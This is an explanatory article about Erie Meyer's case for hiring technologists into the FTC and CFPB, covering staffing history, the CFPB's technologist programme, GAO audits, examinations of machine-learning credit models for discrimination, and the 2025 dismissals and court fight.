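# Erie Meyer on hiring technologists into the agencies that regulate AI

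## Who Erie Meyer is, and what a technologist does in a regulator

Erie Meyer is an American technologist who was chief technologist of two federal regulators, first the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and then the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Since 2025 she has held fellowships at Georgetown, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, where she is now a senior fellow. She argues that a regulator cannot scrutinise a company's algorithms or AI systems without staff who understand how engineers build them. She also argues that these staff should work on a case from its first day instead of only testifying at the end.

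On a June 2026 call about AI liability, Meyer said that "every law is an AI law", meaning that no existing law makes an exception for complex technology (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Liability, Public Safety*, 2026). If she is right, the rules against fraud, deception and discrimination already apply to AI products, and regulators need new laws less than they need staff who can establish what a product does. On the same call, she gave independence as another reason to hire technologists. A friend in Congress had told her that the average congressional staffer has two to five meetings a week with tech industry lobbyists. So there is plenty of technical advice, but much of it comes from people with a financial stake in the answer. Meyer wants officials to have technologists who are paid with public money.

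### Supervision and enforcement

The CFPB enforces federal consumer finance law, which covers mortgages, credit cards, bank accounts and similar products. Congress created it in response to the 2008 financial crisis, and it opened in 2011. The FTC enforces competition law and the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices across most of the economy, from insulin makers to social networks.

An agency of this kind can look at a company through enforcement or supervision. In enforcement, it investigates a firm it suspects of breaking the law, then brings a case or settles one. In supervision, examiners regularly go into a firm to look at its records and systems, before any lawsuit and whether or not anyone has complained. Their findings mostly stay confidential. On the June 2026 call, Meyer compared a lawsuit to a fire truck coming to your house and an exam to the smoke detector inside it.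 The bureau does both, while the FTC works through enforcement.

The comparison to a smoke detector is a good one, but it leaves out the expertise that Meyer's argument depends on. An examiner who looks at a lender's credit model has to know how to recognize a problem, whereas a smoke detector goes off by itself.

### What the job is

At a regulator, a technologist is someone with technical skills (software engineering, data science, design, product management) who works on the agency's cases and policy. In the podcast *How Technologists Can Help Regulators with Erie Meyer and Laura Edelson* (Sherman, Meyer and colleagues, October 2025), Meyer gave as examples a computer scientist, a product manager and a designer who had each worked at a federal agency. The job is not IT support, though Meyer said that when the first technical person joins an office, people ask whether they will be fixing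 the printer.

Laura Edelson, the other guest, is a computer scientist at Northeastern University and a former chief technologist of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. She said regulators need technologists because the answers to some of their legal questions are in technical systems. Sometimes the answer is in the source code, where anybody who reads Python can see it. Sometimes it is in a machine-learning model, and somebody has to run the model under a range of conditions to see how it performs.

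Meyer's own examples are simpler. She once worked on a case where the size of the fine depended on how many people had seen a certain web page. The lawyers were sure that nobody, including the company, could know the number. Meyer opened her browser's developer tools and showed them the code of the site's analytics service, which meant that the company was counting its visitors. Around the time of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, another lawyer thought Facebook could solve the privacy problem by no longer tracking people on facebook.com. Meyer pulled up the website of the lawyer's small home-town newspaper and found a tracking pixel, a piece of code that sends another company a record of the reader's visit.

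The same knowledge helps when a company says it has no records to hand over. Meyer described negotiations in which her team responded by asking what the company used for version control, the software that keeps every past version of a program. Edelson called the idea that code history might not exist "ludicrous". Technologists also know what other records a company is likely to have. For a chatbot that flatters its users, Meyer would ask for the A/B tests, in which a firm gives different versions of a product to different users and compares what they do. Such records can show what the designers intended, which matters to a judge. An office with a technologist can also ask for all the data, instead of accepting a sample picked by the company as it did before.

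These are anecdotes from someone with a stake in the matter, and none of them shows that a case came out differently. They are still useful because they show what the lawyers were missing. Any outside consultant could have found a tracking pixel in a minute, but the lawyers did not know there was anything to find, so they would not have known to call a consultant.

Technologists also design remedies, which are the changes an agency requires a company to make after a violation. A weak remedy leaves the product as it was. The CFPB's *Hiring technologists to protect consumers* lists this work alongside analysing the algorithms that decide which financial products a consumer is eligible for.

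### From building services to investigating companies

Meyer was on her high school's robotics team but chose not to study engineering. Her degree is in journalism and government, according to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Erie Meyer*. She told The Capitol Forum that she got into public service more or less by accident. She did the technical work on a political campaign, and when the candidate won, he took her along to the office of the Ohio attorney general. A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and enforces its consumer protection law. During the financial crisis, when people in Ohio were losing their homes, Meyer built open-source tools there to help them with consumer complaints.

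From there she joined the team that launched the CFPB in 2011. She helped create its complaint system, which people use to report problems with financial companies. By her account, it was on track to take in 10 million complaints in 2026. The system serves the public and also gives investigators leads on companies. Most of her later jobs involved either software for the public or investigations of companies.

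Meyer was on the team that launched the US Digital Service (USDS) at the White House in 2014, as MeriTalk reported, and the Center for Law and the Economy's *Erie Meyer* credits her with writing its first line of code. USDS was on the building side, bringing technologists into government to modernise the services agencies deliver to the public. In 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the DOGE service. After USDS, Meyer went to Code for America, a non-profit with a national network of technical people who try to make their cities work better.

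Technologists at a regulator use the same skills for a different purpose. A USDS engineer studied an agency's system in order to repair it, and succeeded when people could use the service. At the FTC or the bureau, the system belongs to a company that may have good reason to keep quiet about it, and the technologists' work becomes evidence, a rule or a term in a settlement. An administration could therefore hire hundreds of engineers for its websites and leave its investigators no better equipped. The FTC made this distinction in 2023, when it said its new technologists would go beyond building products and services and work with attorneys to enforce the law.

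### The FTC's five technologists

Meyer moved to the FTC in 2018 as technology adviser to Rohit Chopra, one of its five commissioners. The best public account of the agency's shortage of technologists is the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Oversight of the Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the transcript of a hearing on 8 May 2019. Jan Schakowsky, the Illinois Democrat who chaired it, counted five technologists in an agency of about a thousand people. The post of chief technologist was vacant. She counted some 40 staff working on privacy and data security, while Britain's privacy regulator had about 500 employees.

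All five commissioners, from both parties, agreed that more technologists working directly with the staff attorneys would help. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter said the FTC puts an economist on every case and could benefit from technologists in the same way. Chopra agreed with her "completely". Another congressman asked whether the agency would hire technologists to look for bias in AI, and the chairman, Joseph Simons, said he had no specific plan to without more resources. AI was already a concern for the FTC, which had recently brought a case against a background-screening company whose algorithm wrongly linked people to criminal records.

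Noah Phillips, a Republican commissioner, supported hiring more technologists but made the strongest case against relying on them. A permanent employee knows only some of the many technologies, he argued, and the agency could use the same money to hire the right outside expert for each case. Neil Chilson, the last chief technologist before the post fell vacant, had made a similar point to Marketplace (2019) a month earlier. He said chief technologists were typically academics who stayed for about a year, while cases ran for many years, so the chief technologist was never the main technical expert on any of them. Simons objected that the post came with no staff and no direct link to the bureaus that bring the cases, and he moved it to a new technology task force in the Bureau of Competition.

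Phillips is surely right about trials, where a court wants somebody who has spent years on the exact technology in dispute. Hiring outside experts helps less in the months before a trial, when the agency is still working out what to ask for, and it seems a poor fit for supervision, which may never lead to a lawsuit. Simons also told the committee that one task of his five technologists was to find the outside experts. So an agency that relies on outside experts still needs some technologists on staff, and the real disagreement is over how many it needs and where they should work. Chilson's point about short tenures is a stronger argument against a lone figurehead than against a permanent team.

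Lina Khan became FTC chair in June 2021 and made Meyer her chief technologist that month. Meyer used the job largely to recruit, and left in October. At the agency's PrivacyCon conference in July, Digiday's *Now hiring* reported, she said the FTC was moving away from "a legalistic approach to addressing data abuses". Investigations would involve privacy engineers, designers, financial analysts and product managers. She complained that under the older approach a company could comply on paper and change nothing in practice. She also said at the event that the FTC could make companies turn over algorithms they had used in illegal data practices, according to IAPP's *FTC officials talk obtaining illicit algorithms, scrutinizing data harvesting*. To do that, an agency needs someone who can tell whether it has received the right algorithm.

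When she left, the FTC had nine technologists. Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants* compared that with figures for Europe's data protection authorities from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group. Germany had 99 technical specialists, France and Spain had 30 each, and Ireland had 28. The comparison is rough, since those authorities deal only with data protection and some of the FTC's nine worked on competition. The Irish group thought even the European authorities lacked the capacity to understand what tech companies do with people's data.

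Money was one obstacle to hiring. Jessica Rich, a former director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, told Digiday that the agency also had no career path for technologists, so the good ones eventually left. It also wasn't much fun to be the only technologist in a division, because every colleague brought you every technical question. That suggests hiring technologists in groups, since hiring one per office may be the cheapest way to start but also the most likely to fail.

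In February 2023 the FTC opened an Office of Technology under Stephanie Nguyen, who had been Meyer's deputy. In PopSci's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*, Nguyen said the office would hire about 12 people, roughly doubling the number of technologists. If the hiring went to plan, the agency had around two dozen. *A Compromise to Fund the Federal Trade Commission’s Office of Technology* (Frazier, 2024) gives the FTC's total staff in 2024 as 1,349, so technologists would have risen from about one employee in 200 in 2019 to roughly one in 55.

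The office's first priority was to support investigations and lawsuits, for instance by checking a company's claims about an "AI-powered" product. Its founding announcement also included a reply to Phillips, nearly four years later: the FTC could no longer "rely solely on a case-by-case approach to engaging experts". The agency's technologists had already influenced some of its orders, which had begun to require companies to use phishing-resistant login checks and to publish and follow a schedule for deleting data. An engineer can verify terms like these more easily than a general promise to take reasonable care.

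The office was still vulnerable after it added staff. By September 2024 the House was proposing a budget for the FTC $37 million below the previous level. Frazier, who wanted Congress to fund the office, thought its opponents objected mainly to Khan's rule-making and had little against technical expertise itself. In October 2025 Meyer said the FTC still had a chief technologist and a number of the technologists it had hired under President Biden.

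Meyer left the FTC more than a year before its Office of Technology opened. Chopra became director of the CFPB in the autumn of 2021, and she followed him there that October as chief technologist. Unlike the FTC, the CFPB had a corps of examiners for technologists to work with, and Chopra had already told Congress that he wanted technologists working beside the lawyers.

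## The CFPB's programme to hire technologists, 2022 to 2024

In February 2022, four months after Meyer arrived, the CFPB began piloting the Technologist Program by placing data scientists in its supervision and enforcement teams. Most of the bureau's staff were economists and lawyers, and they had new leads to investigate. Chopra had opened an investigation into Big Tech's payment platforms, and the bureau had asked tech workers to report misconduct at financial technology companies, according to a Protocol interview excerpted in Slashdot's *In Its Battle With Big Tech, the CFPB is Building an Army*.

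Meyer announced an expansion of the programme that July in the CFPB's *Technologists wanted*, a blog post and job advertisement. The bureau now wanted designers, product managers and engineers as well as data scientists. Nextgov's *CFPB expands technologist hiring program* put the number of technologists at about 25. They would serve two-year terms, which the bureau could extend to four years, and could work from anywhere in the country. For comparison, the whole enforcement division had about 150 staff, according to an American Banker estimate reported by Payments Dive.

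Meyer believed the best way to recruit technical people was to be candid about the difficulties, so she told them these would be "hard but important jobs". The jobs would let them stop discussing how AI might be used some day and work on problems consumers already had.

### What the new staff were for

Meyer's post named three tasks. One was to find dark patterns, which are screens designed to trick people into doing things they didn't intend, such as agreeing to a fee. She wanted people with a background in product design or user experience for this task. If a cancel button is hard to find, a designer is more likely than a lawyer to know how the company would have tested where to put it and what records the test would have left.

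Another task was to make sense of the data behind credit decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Meyer argued that the bureau could not apply it to companies built on surveillance of their customers without understanding those companies' products and data in depth. She assigned this work to data specialists and product managers. Data specialists can work out what a model does with its inputs. Product managers in tech companies help decide what a product is for and how to measure its success, so they know where to look for the decision that led to an unfair result.

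The last task was to spot failing systems. Many financial institutions still run on what Meyer called "rickety mainframes", large central computers that can be decades old. Software engineers would look for weaknesses that could harm customers or the wider economy, and would make sure the bureau could inspect the systems. This work has little to do with AI, so a bureau that hired only machine-learning experts would have missed much of what Meyer wanted to check.

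### Who reported to whom

According to the hiring guide the CFPB wrote for other agencies, Meyer, as chief technologist, advised the director and led the programme, while the senior technologists reported to the heads of Supervision and Enforcement. The bureau said it did this to signal that technical expertise mattered. This also gave the people running exams and investigations their own technical adviser, and kept the chief technologist from becoming the isolated figure that the FTC's chairman had complained about in 2019.

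The other technologists reported to the senior ones but worked inside the exam and case teams. The bureau didn't explain why, but the arrangement probably gave engineers a boss who could judge their work and kept lawyers from waiting until a case was nearly finished to ask for technical help. The bureau did not expect technologists to know consumer finance law or particular markets, so it paired them with attorneys and market experts, who could keep them from spending weeks on a flaw that broke no law.

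All the technologists also met regularly with Meyer to get support and show each other unfinished work. This was a remedy for the loneliness that Jessica Rich had described at the FTC. They also checked in with people of the same trade elsewhere in the bureau. For instance, a designer on an investigation would meet the designers of the bureau's own digital products for peer review, because a lone designer on a team of lawyers has nobody to catch a mistake.

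This arrangement caused some confusion about who was in charge. A junior technologist reported to a senior technologist but also had to satisfy a case team and fit into the chief technologist's strategy for the whole programme. It is probably still better than a central pool that lends technologists out on request, because lawyers who don't know what a technologist could add won't request one.

### Jobs for other agencies to copy

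The bureau put its job descriptions in the guide and invited federal, state and local agencies to reuse them. The descriptions cover three levels, listed in the table with the salaries Nextgov reported in 2022.

| Level | Main work | Salary range in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior technologist | Sets technical strategy, advises agency leaders and manages other technologists | $138,502 to $240,000 |
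| Program technologist | Leads small investigative teams and watches new companies entering the market | $117,876 to $214,923 |
| Associate technologist | Does investigative research and technical analysis on a team | $112,154 to $170,560 |

Every level requires a year of relevant experience, such as building software or doing research. Senior applicants must also have advised leaders on technical matters and guided staff on a project. None of the descriptions lists experience in law or finance as a qualification. The associate must keep enough documentation for somebody else to verify an analysis and, if necessary, reproduce it. Private companies don't always require this, but an agency may have to defend its analysis against a company's experts.

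The guide also lists ways to hire. An agency can start with its existing technical staff, as the bureau did by moving some employees into policy or investigative work for 120 days. It can borrow people from other federal agencies, or from universities and state governments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets them keep their employment rights and benefits. The guide also describes an authority for hiring outsiders, meant to bring in ideas from the private sector, with the same two-year and four-year limits that applied to the bureau's recruits. An agency facing a severe shortage of candidates may qualify for direct hiring, which skips the usual rating and ranking of applicants.

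The 120-day assignment is the easiest of these for a small office to copy, since it needs no new position. But it is much shorter than a typical big investigation, so a technologist has time to show lawyers how technologists can help, but not to stay until the case ends.

The bureau also held training sessions for federal and state enforcers on subjects such as biometrics and the harms that algorithms can do, according to its *Bringing tech enforcers together to protect consumers*. At one session, *Building Cases with Data and Tech*, Meyer and her CFPB colleagues discussed the myths that investigators run into when they look for technical facts. The panel included a senior enforcement technologist, two data scientists and a litigator.

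### The push in 2024

On 26 March 2024, Chopra and Meyer (2024) named three short-term goals for the bureau in *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra and Chief Technologist Erie Meyer*. They would embed more technologists across its core functions, do more research on new technologies, and support competition, partly by explaining to firms what existing law required of them. The bureau released the statement alongside others from federal and state agencies (The Credit Union Connection, *CFPB Joins Federal and State Agencies in Coordinated Statements on Tech*).

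By then, Chopra and Meyer wrote, technologists were taking part in examinations, investigations and other proceedings. They were looking at algorithms and AI in lending, checking whether companies complied with the law and identifying dark patterns. This was the work the programme was designed for. But the statement gave no headcount, target or deadline, and after two years Chopra and Meyer still said the bureau had "piloted" the hiring.

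That spring the bureau also began to recruit on behalf of other agencies. The CFPB's *Public Interest Tech Jobs* offered technologists a single application that several agencies could consider, including the Justice Department, the FTC, the housing department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against workplace discrimination. Applicants with the right experience would take a skills assessment, and the agencies could then choose from those who passed. The bureau closed applications for senior technologists on 28 May and planned to advertise for program technologists in the summer.

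Pooled hiring was a sensible approach. An agency that hires two technologists on its own has to write the notice, find someone able to judge the candidates and run the whole process. An agency without technologists will struggle most with the judging, and pooled hiring lets it rely on a test that others have already set up.

In the autumn the bureau invited recent graduates to apply for two tracks, one to "Regulate Tech and AI" and the other to build the bureau's own digital services. It accepted associate degrees and vocational certificates as well as doctorates, and applicants could count unpaid internships and student organisations towards the required year of experience. Meyer spoke at the CFPB's *Virtual info session* (2024) on 4 November, the day before the presidential election.

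The graduates' track departed from the original idea. In 2022 Meyer wanted people with enough experience to see through a company's explanations, and new graduates have rarely sat in the meetings where a company decides what to test or what to keep. But an agency that hires only mid-career people on short terms has to keep replacing them, while graduates might stay if it can offer them a career.

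### Can a regulator afford them?

A common objection is that government can't match what tech companies pay. The bureau could come closer than most agencies, since its money comes from the Federal Reserve and it could pay more than the General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal employees. But a top salary of $240,000 is still well below what a senior engineer can earn at a large tech company once stock is included. In 2021 a group of Republican senators introduced a bill to bring the bureau's salaries down to the General Schedule.

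Meyer says people want the work anyway. On the October 2025 podcast with Sherman and colleagues, she said that every time she had posted a job for a technologist to protect consumers or help small businesses, she got "like a thousand job applicants". She thought the jobs appealed especially to people who work on trust and safety at tech companies and have to fight their colleagues to get the right thing done. Edelson, who had left an industry career that made her sad, said government doesn't have to compete with the private sector, because it offers something different. She said plenty of technologists want enough to support a family but don't need $10 million in stock options.

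The figure of a thousand is Meyer's own recollection, and it doesn't show how many of the applicants were good. She told Feiner in *The technology team at financial regulator CFPB has been gutted* that the people she hired were senior staff from Big Tech firms and leading universities, the kind that hiring teams "fight tooth and nail over". Chopra was more guarded when asked in Axios' *Why the CFPB cares about tech and AI* (2023) whether he had been able to staff up. He said there was "no question" that the bureau had people with expertise in data science, AI and user experience, but that bringing technical talent into a regulator had its challenges and the bureau had to help those people succeed.

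On balance, the pay objection looks weak for a programme of this size. The bureau wanted about 25 people, and it could find them among the small minority of technologists who would accept less money for this kind of work. The objection would be much stronger against a plan to hire thousands, and it is also stronger for agencies on ordinary government pay. The bureau's experience doesn't show whether those agencies would attract the same people.

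### What the auditors found

The best outside evidence on the bureau's technical skills comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Patrick McHenry, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, had asked GAO whether financial regulators had the expertise to oversee new technology. GAO's *Financial Technology* (2023) covers the bureau and four regulators of banks and credit unions. None of the five had systematic data on its staff's skills, so GAO reviewed 181 position descriptions and 30 vacancy notices. It also held 16 focus groups with a total of 90 staff.

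Only 17 of the bureau's 56 position descriptions (30%) mentioned any technological skill, compared with 69% to 86% at the other four agencies. Three mentioned AI or machine learning. Of the bureau's 12 vacancy notices, ten mentioned a technological skill and four mentioned knowledge of AI or machine learning. GAO pointed out that position descriptions are an imperfect guide because people learn skills on the job. The contrast still fits Meyer's diagnosis, since the bureau was advertising for skills that most of its existing jobs didn't call for.

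Fewer than half of the participants in GAO's focus groups said they had any technological skills. In 15 of the 16 groups, staff recalled situations in which more of these skills would have helped. Staff in one group wished they had known more about coding when they analysed an institution's data. In one of the two groups held at the bureau, staff said there weren't enough specialists to consult. GAO warned that these views might not be typical of the agencies' staff, but they came from people doing the work, and GAO collected them after the Technologist Program had begun.

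GAO counted the programme as a way of building expertise but criticised the planning around it. The bureau was the only one of the five agencies that followed none of GAO's recommended practice on strategic workforce planning. Its officials said it had no new workforce plan yet because the executives responsible had only recently joined. They also said they had not identified a need to collect data on staff's financial technology skills, and believed the skills they already required were sufficient.

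That was a strange thing for the bureau to say a year after Meyer announced that it needed more technologists. One explanation is that Chopra and Meyer drove the programme without changing how the rest of the bureau thought about staffing, which would have made it depend heavily on who was in charge.

In three recommendations, GAO advised the bureau to identify the financial technology skills it needed, collect data on the skills its staff had and measure whether its training closed the gap, and to set performance measures for its Office of Competition and Innovation and for its own use of technology in supervision. The bureau neither agreed nor disagreed, but indicated that it would act. In June 2024 officials reported that they had begun the process of hiring staff for the workforce planning and were developing the measures. In April 2025 the bureau reported that it had paused work on all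 three recommendations pending direction from its new leadership. GAO still listed them as open on a page with updates as late as November 2025. The recommendations to the other four agencies were also open, though most of those agencies had reported some progress during 2025.

GAO did not examine whether technologists improved the bureau's cases. According to a law firm's summary on JD Supra, the bureau itself largely attributed its 2023 enforcement results, more than $3.5 billion in fines and compensation, to its new "team of technologists". That is hard to believe, because a single settlement over illegal advance fees for credit repair included a $2.7 billion judgment, and an investigator can see that a company charged too early without understanding an algorithm. Either the bureau exaggerated the technologists' role or the law firm read too much into a passing mention.

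### How many people the bureau hired

The bureau does not appear to have published a count of the technologists it hired. Chopra gave Axios no number in 2023, and he and Meyer gave none in their 2024 statement. The best estimate comes from reports of the technologists' dismissal. Context's *Technologists among scores fired at consumer watchdog* reported that the Trump administration dismissed up to 20 technologists on 13 February 2025, and Meyer told its reporter that this was all or very nearly all of them. Feiner's sources also put the number at around 20.

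If that is right, the team was probably smaller at the end than the 25 or so people the bureau had set out to add in 2022, although some recruits may have joined and left before then. The bureau had about 1,700 employees, so roughly one in 85 was a technologist on the programme. That is a smaller share than the FTC's, even though the bureau had to staff supervision as well as enforcement.

The technologists' term appointments also made them easy to remove. Bureau officials had told GAO that the programme used such appointments to support "time-bound initiatives". Such appointments suit a single investigation, but examiners return to the same companies year after year, and Meyer argues that they need technical colleagues every time. American Banker's *Trump officials fire dozens of Chopra's hires at CFPB* (2025) reported that the new administration dismissed more than 100 of the bureau's temporary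 and term employees that February, and the technologists were among them.

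## AI credit models and chatbots under examination, and the cuts that followed

The bureau published the clearest record of its technologists' work a month before the dismissals and days before the change of government. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a special issue on advanced technologies, covers examinations of credit card and auto lenders that used scoring models, some of which they had built with machine learning, to decide who got credit. Technologists, examiners, attorneys and economists worked on the exams together. The bureau named no lenders and wrote "institutions" even where a finding might concern only one, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies it examined.

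### The law the examiners applied

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans lenders from discriminating against applicants by race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because their income comes from public assistance. A lender that turns somebody down must also give specific reasons. The bureau sets out the details in Regulation B.

The plainest kind of discrimination is disparate treatment, such as a model that uses race, or a stand-in for race, as an input. Disparate impact is harder to see. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), explains that it covers practices that are neutral on their face but hurt people in a protected group. For example, a model may contain no information about race and still turn down far more Black applicants than white ones.

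Under this theory, a disparity alone doesn't make a model illegal. The lender can defend the model by arguing that it meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will default. That defense fails if another model would meet the need about as well with a smaller disparity. Lawyers call the other model a less discriminatory alternative, and much of the January 2025 report is about whether such models existed and whether lenders had looked for them.

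### What the exam teams found

At the credit card lenders, the teams compared who got cards and at what price. Black and Hispanic applicants had worse outcomes than white applicants. Some scoring models contributed to the gap across several card products, particularly for Black applicants. The bureau did not publish the size of any gap.

The teams then looked for alternatives themselves, using open-source software that automatically searches for less biased versions of a model. They kept the lender's credit strategy and machine-learning algorithm the same, which made it harder for a lender to object that the alternative belonged to a different business. For most of the models they reviewed, the teams found alternatives that seemed able to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well as the original.

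The bureau was right to word this finding cautiously. No lender had yet run its business on one of these alternatives, and the bureau published neither accuracy figures nor the lenders' side of the story. The examiners told the lenders to do their own search, using methods that suited the complexity of their models, but didn't order anyone to adopt the teams' models. If a model produced a disparity, the lender had to document which business need the model served, how the lender measured success, how each alternative affected accuracy, and why it chose the model it did. The card lenders had begun to comply.

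Some auto lenders' models had more than a thousand input variables, including data that lenders don't traditionally use for credit scoring. Having that many inputs makes it hard to notice when one, or some combination, acts as a stand-in for race. The lenders kept any input that appeared to add accuracy, without working out how much it added. They had no clear business justification for some of the inputs that, by their own analysis, best predicted membership in a protected group. Examiners told the lenders to review inputs before using them in a model.

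Auto lenders also had trouble explaining refusals. When a model is too complicated to read directly, a lender may use a separate method to estimate which inputs most affected the score, and that estimate can be wrong. The lenders had not checked that their methods picked the right reasons. An applicant who gets the wrong reason may spend a year fixing the wrong problem. Examiners told the lenders to test their methods, and the lenders reported on their efforts.

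### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. Suppose a lender uses Model A to decide on applications from two groups, and someone then trains Model B on the same data.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of who repays | 85.0% | 84.8% |
| Approval rate, group 1 | 60% | 59% |
| Approval rate, group 2 | 42% | 50% |
| Group 2 rate divided by group 1 rate | 0.70 | 0.85 |

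Model B makes two more mistakes per 1,000 borrowers, but it approves 80 more of every 1,000 applicants in group 2 and 10 fewer of every 1,000 in group 1. The lender could still object that the extra mistakes are expensive, since one default can wipe out the profit on many good loans. Whether 84.8% is close enough to 85.0% is therefore partly a business question, which is why the examiners wanted lenders to set their benchmarks in writing.

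An economist can calculate the 0.70 from the lender's records of who applied and who got credit, and the bureau had plenty of economists. But somebody has to create Model B by retraining the model on the lender's data and testing it on borrowers it hasn't seen. An examiner who has nobody to do this can ask the lender whether a better model is possible, but can't check the answer. This is the best support in the bureau's record for Meyer's argument.

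The model builder may not have to be a government employee. BLDS, a private company, sells statistical analysis to both financial institutions and government bodies, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). An agency could hire such a firm for a single exam, much as Noah Phillips recommended at the FTC. But some of the lenders may also be the firm's clients.

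### Chatbots, and how other regulators examined AI

The CFPB's 2023 report, *Chatbots in consumer finance*, shows technical staff working from complaints. When the bureau released it that June, it said it had received numerous complaints from frustrated bank customers. By the report's estimate, 98 million people in the US had used a financial company's chatbot in 2022. Some got stuck in what the bureau called "doom loops", in which the chatbot keeps repeating unhelpful answers and never passes the customer to a person (Katten's *Is your AI intelligent enough?*). Meyer told Sherman and colleagues that information from the public had fuelled the report. Bureau officials also told GAO that it followed a review of several financial institutions that focused on tools marketed as AI. Staff who understood chatbots could help work out why customers were getting stuck.

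Other financial regulators mostly examined how firms managed and described their AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reviewed AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023. Many managed the risks satisfactorily. Some classified their AI models as low risk, which can mean less frequent checks. The seven banks gave only limited information on how they tested for bias. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission examined about 30 investment advisers. Most lacked comprehensive policies on AI, and several had misrepresented how they used it.

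The National Credit Union Administration was the least equipped to examine AI. Its guidance on checking models covered only interest-rate risk models, and it had no power to examine the technology companies that sell AI to credit unions.

The OCC asked banks what bias testing they had done and got little information in response, whereas the bureau's teams could build an alternative model and check for themselves. Industry also has a reason to want these skills in government. Three private-sector organisations told GAO they feared that examiners without experience of AI would burden firms with unwarranted exams. One AI provider also told GAO that credit unions using its model reported 40% more approvals for women and people of colour. That is a company's claim about its own product, and an examiner would need much the same skills to confirm it as to find a disparity.

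### The lawyers' objection

Industry lawyers writing in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor called the January 2025 report the clearest set of directives yet on alternative models. They concluded that the bureau expected lenders to analyse every underwriting model for disparate impact and search for alternatives. They thought examiners who ran their own statistics might become more aggressive towards lenders that hadn't done that work. They also noted that the bureau wanted accurate reasons for refusals but still hadn't specified how to get them from a machine-learning model.

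This reading leads to a procedural objection, because an agency that wants to create a new duty normally proposes a rule and takes comments. Here, lenders learned of the bureau's expectations through confidential exams and a summary it issued in an administration's last days.

The bureau answered that it had created no new duty, because lenders had to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act whether they used AI or older methods. The lawyers replied that, to their knowledge, nobody in the industry had suggested otherwise. On credit refusals, the bureau could cite its official commentary on Regulation B, which says the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered", and two of its circulars from 2022 and 2023.

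The bureau has the stronger argument on refusals, since the Act itself requires specific reasons. Its position on alternative models was less secure because that duty depended on disparate impact, which Regulation B read into the Act, and a later director could try to rewrite the regulation. The lawyers predicted that the basic principles would survive the change of administration, but they were proved wrong on disparate impact within 15 months.

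### February 2025

Meyer resigned on 7 February 2025, the day Russell Vought, President Trump's budget director, took over as acting director of the bureau. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Vought stopped nearly all of the bureau's work. The exam teams were still reviewing the auto lenders' new procedures in January, and that review presumably stopped too.

The employees' union and several other groups sued. Meyer gave evidence for them, and her declarations are a good example of what a technologist can tell a court. On 14 February, Meyer (2025) warned in *Second Declaration of Erie Meyer* that the bureau might soon lose twelve years of records, including its examinations of financial companies. She also worried that somebody might delete the audit logs, which record who has opened a file. Without them, no one could show whether a tech company moving into finance had looked at confidential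 data about its competitors. The same day, the court ordered the bureau to preserve its data.

The National Treasury Employees Union's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Supplemental Declarations* (2025) includes Meyer's third declaration, dated 27 February. The declaration lists 32 cancelled cybersecurity contracts for work such as virus scanning, trying to break into the bureau's own systems to find weaknesses, and analyzing the audit logs. She explained that contractors normally delete a government client's data soon after a contract ends. The bureau could therefore lose records without anyone ordering their deletion, and a judge might easily miss that risk.

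Meyer had already left by then, and she relied on former colleagues, another witness's declaration and the list DOGE had posted online. She described a risk of data loss but didn't show that any data had disappeared. A contracting officer at the bureau, who testified under a pseudonym, supported much of her account and knew of no effort to preserve data held by the contractors. The officer also said that the bureau had cancelled all its contracts with outside experts, including those working on pending cases. The bureau moved to get rid of these consultants, who might have replaced its technologists, in the same week it dismissed the technologists.

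Adam Martinez, the bureau's chief operating officer, gave a different account for the government, saying that security monitoring continued and that the order to stop work was not unusual for a change of leadership. Brian Shearer, who ran the bureau's policy planning office and had been involved in each of its transitions, replied that it had never happened before. He said that exams already under way had continued in earlier transitions.

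On 28 March the judge sided with the union. She wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* that without an injunction the defendants would "eliminate the agency before the Court has the opportunity to decide" whether that was legal. Her order, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* records, required the bureau to keep its data, rescind the contract terminations and reinstate its term employees, who included the technologists.

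That October, Meyer told Sherman and colleagues that the bureau's technologists had been "fired, unfired, fired, unfired" but were still there. She understood from court records that they weren't allowed to do work such as supervising big technology companies that had moved into finance.

### Why the administration made the cuts

Jonathan McKernan, then Trump's nominee for director, told senators in February 2025 that he was committed to "right-sizing" the bureau. Critics had accused it since its early years of overstepping its authority. Vought told the Federal Reserve that the bureau had enough money to last the fiscal year.

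These are reasons for a smaller bureau, but some evidence suggests that the administration wanted no bureau at all. One employee testified that Martinez had told a meeting the bureau was in "wind down mode". Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026) reported Democratic senators' objection that the White House had first tried to destroy the bureau. None of the stated reasons is about technologists. The bureau dismissed them along with its other term staff, so the dismissals are not evidence of how good their work was.

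### The bureau in 2026

Trump nominated Brian Johnson as the bureau's director in June 2026. Johnson is a Capital One executive who was the bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term. The bureau had been largely inoperable since Trump returned to office, according to Sweet (2026) in *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson*, and much of its recent activity had been undoing its earlier work.

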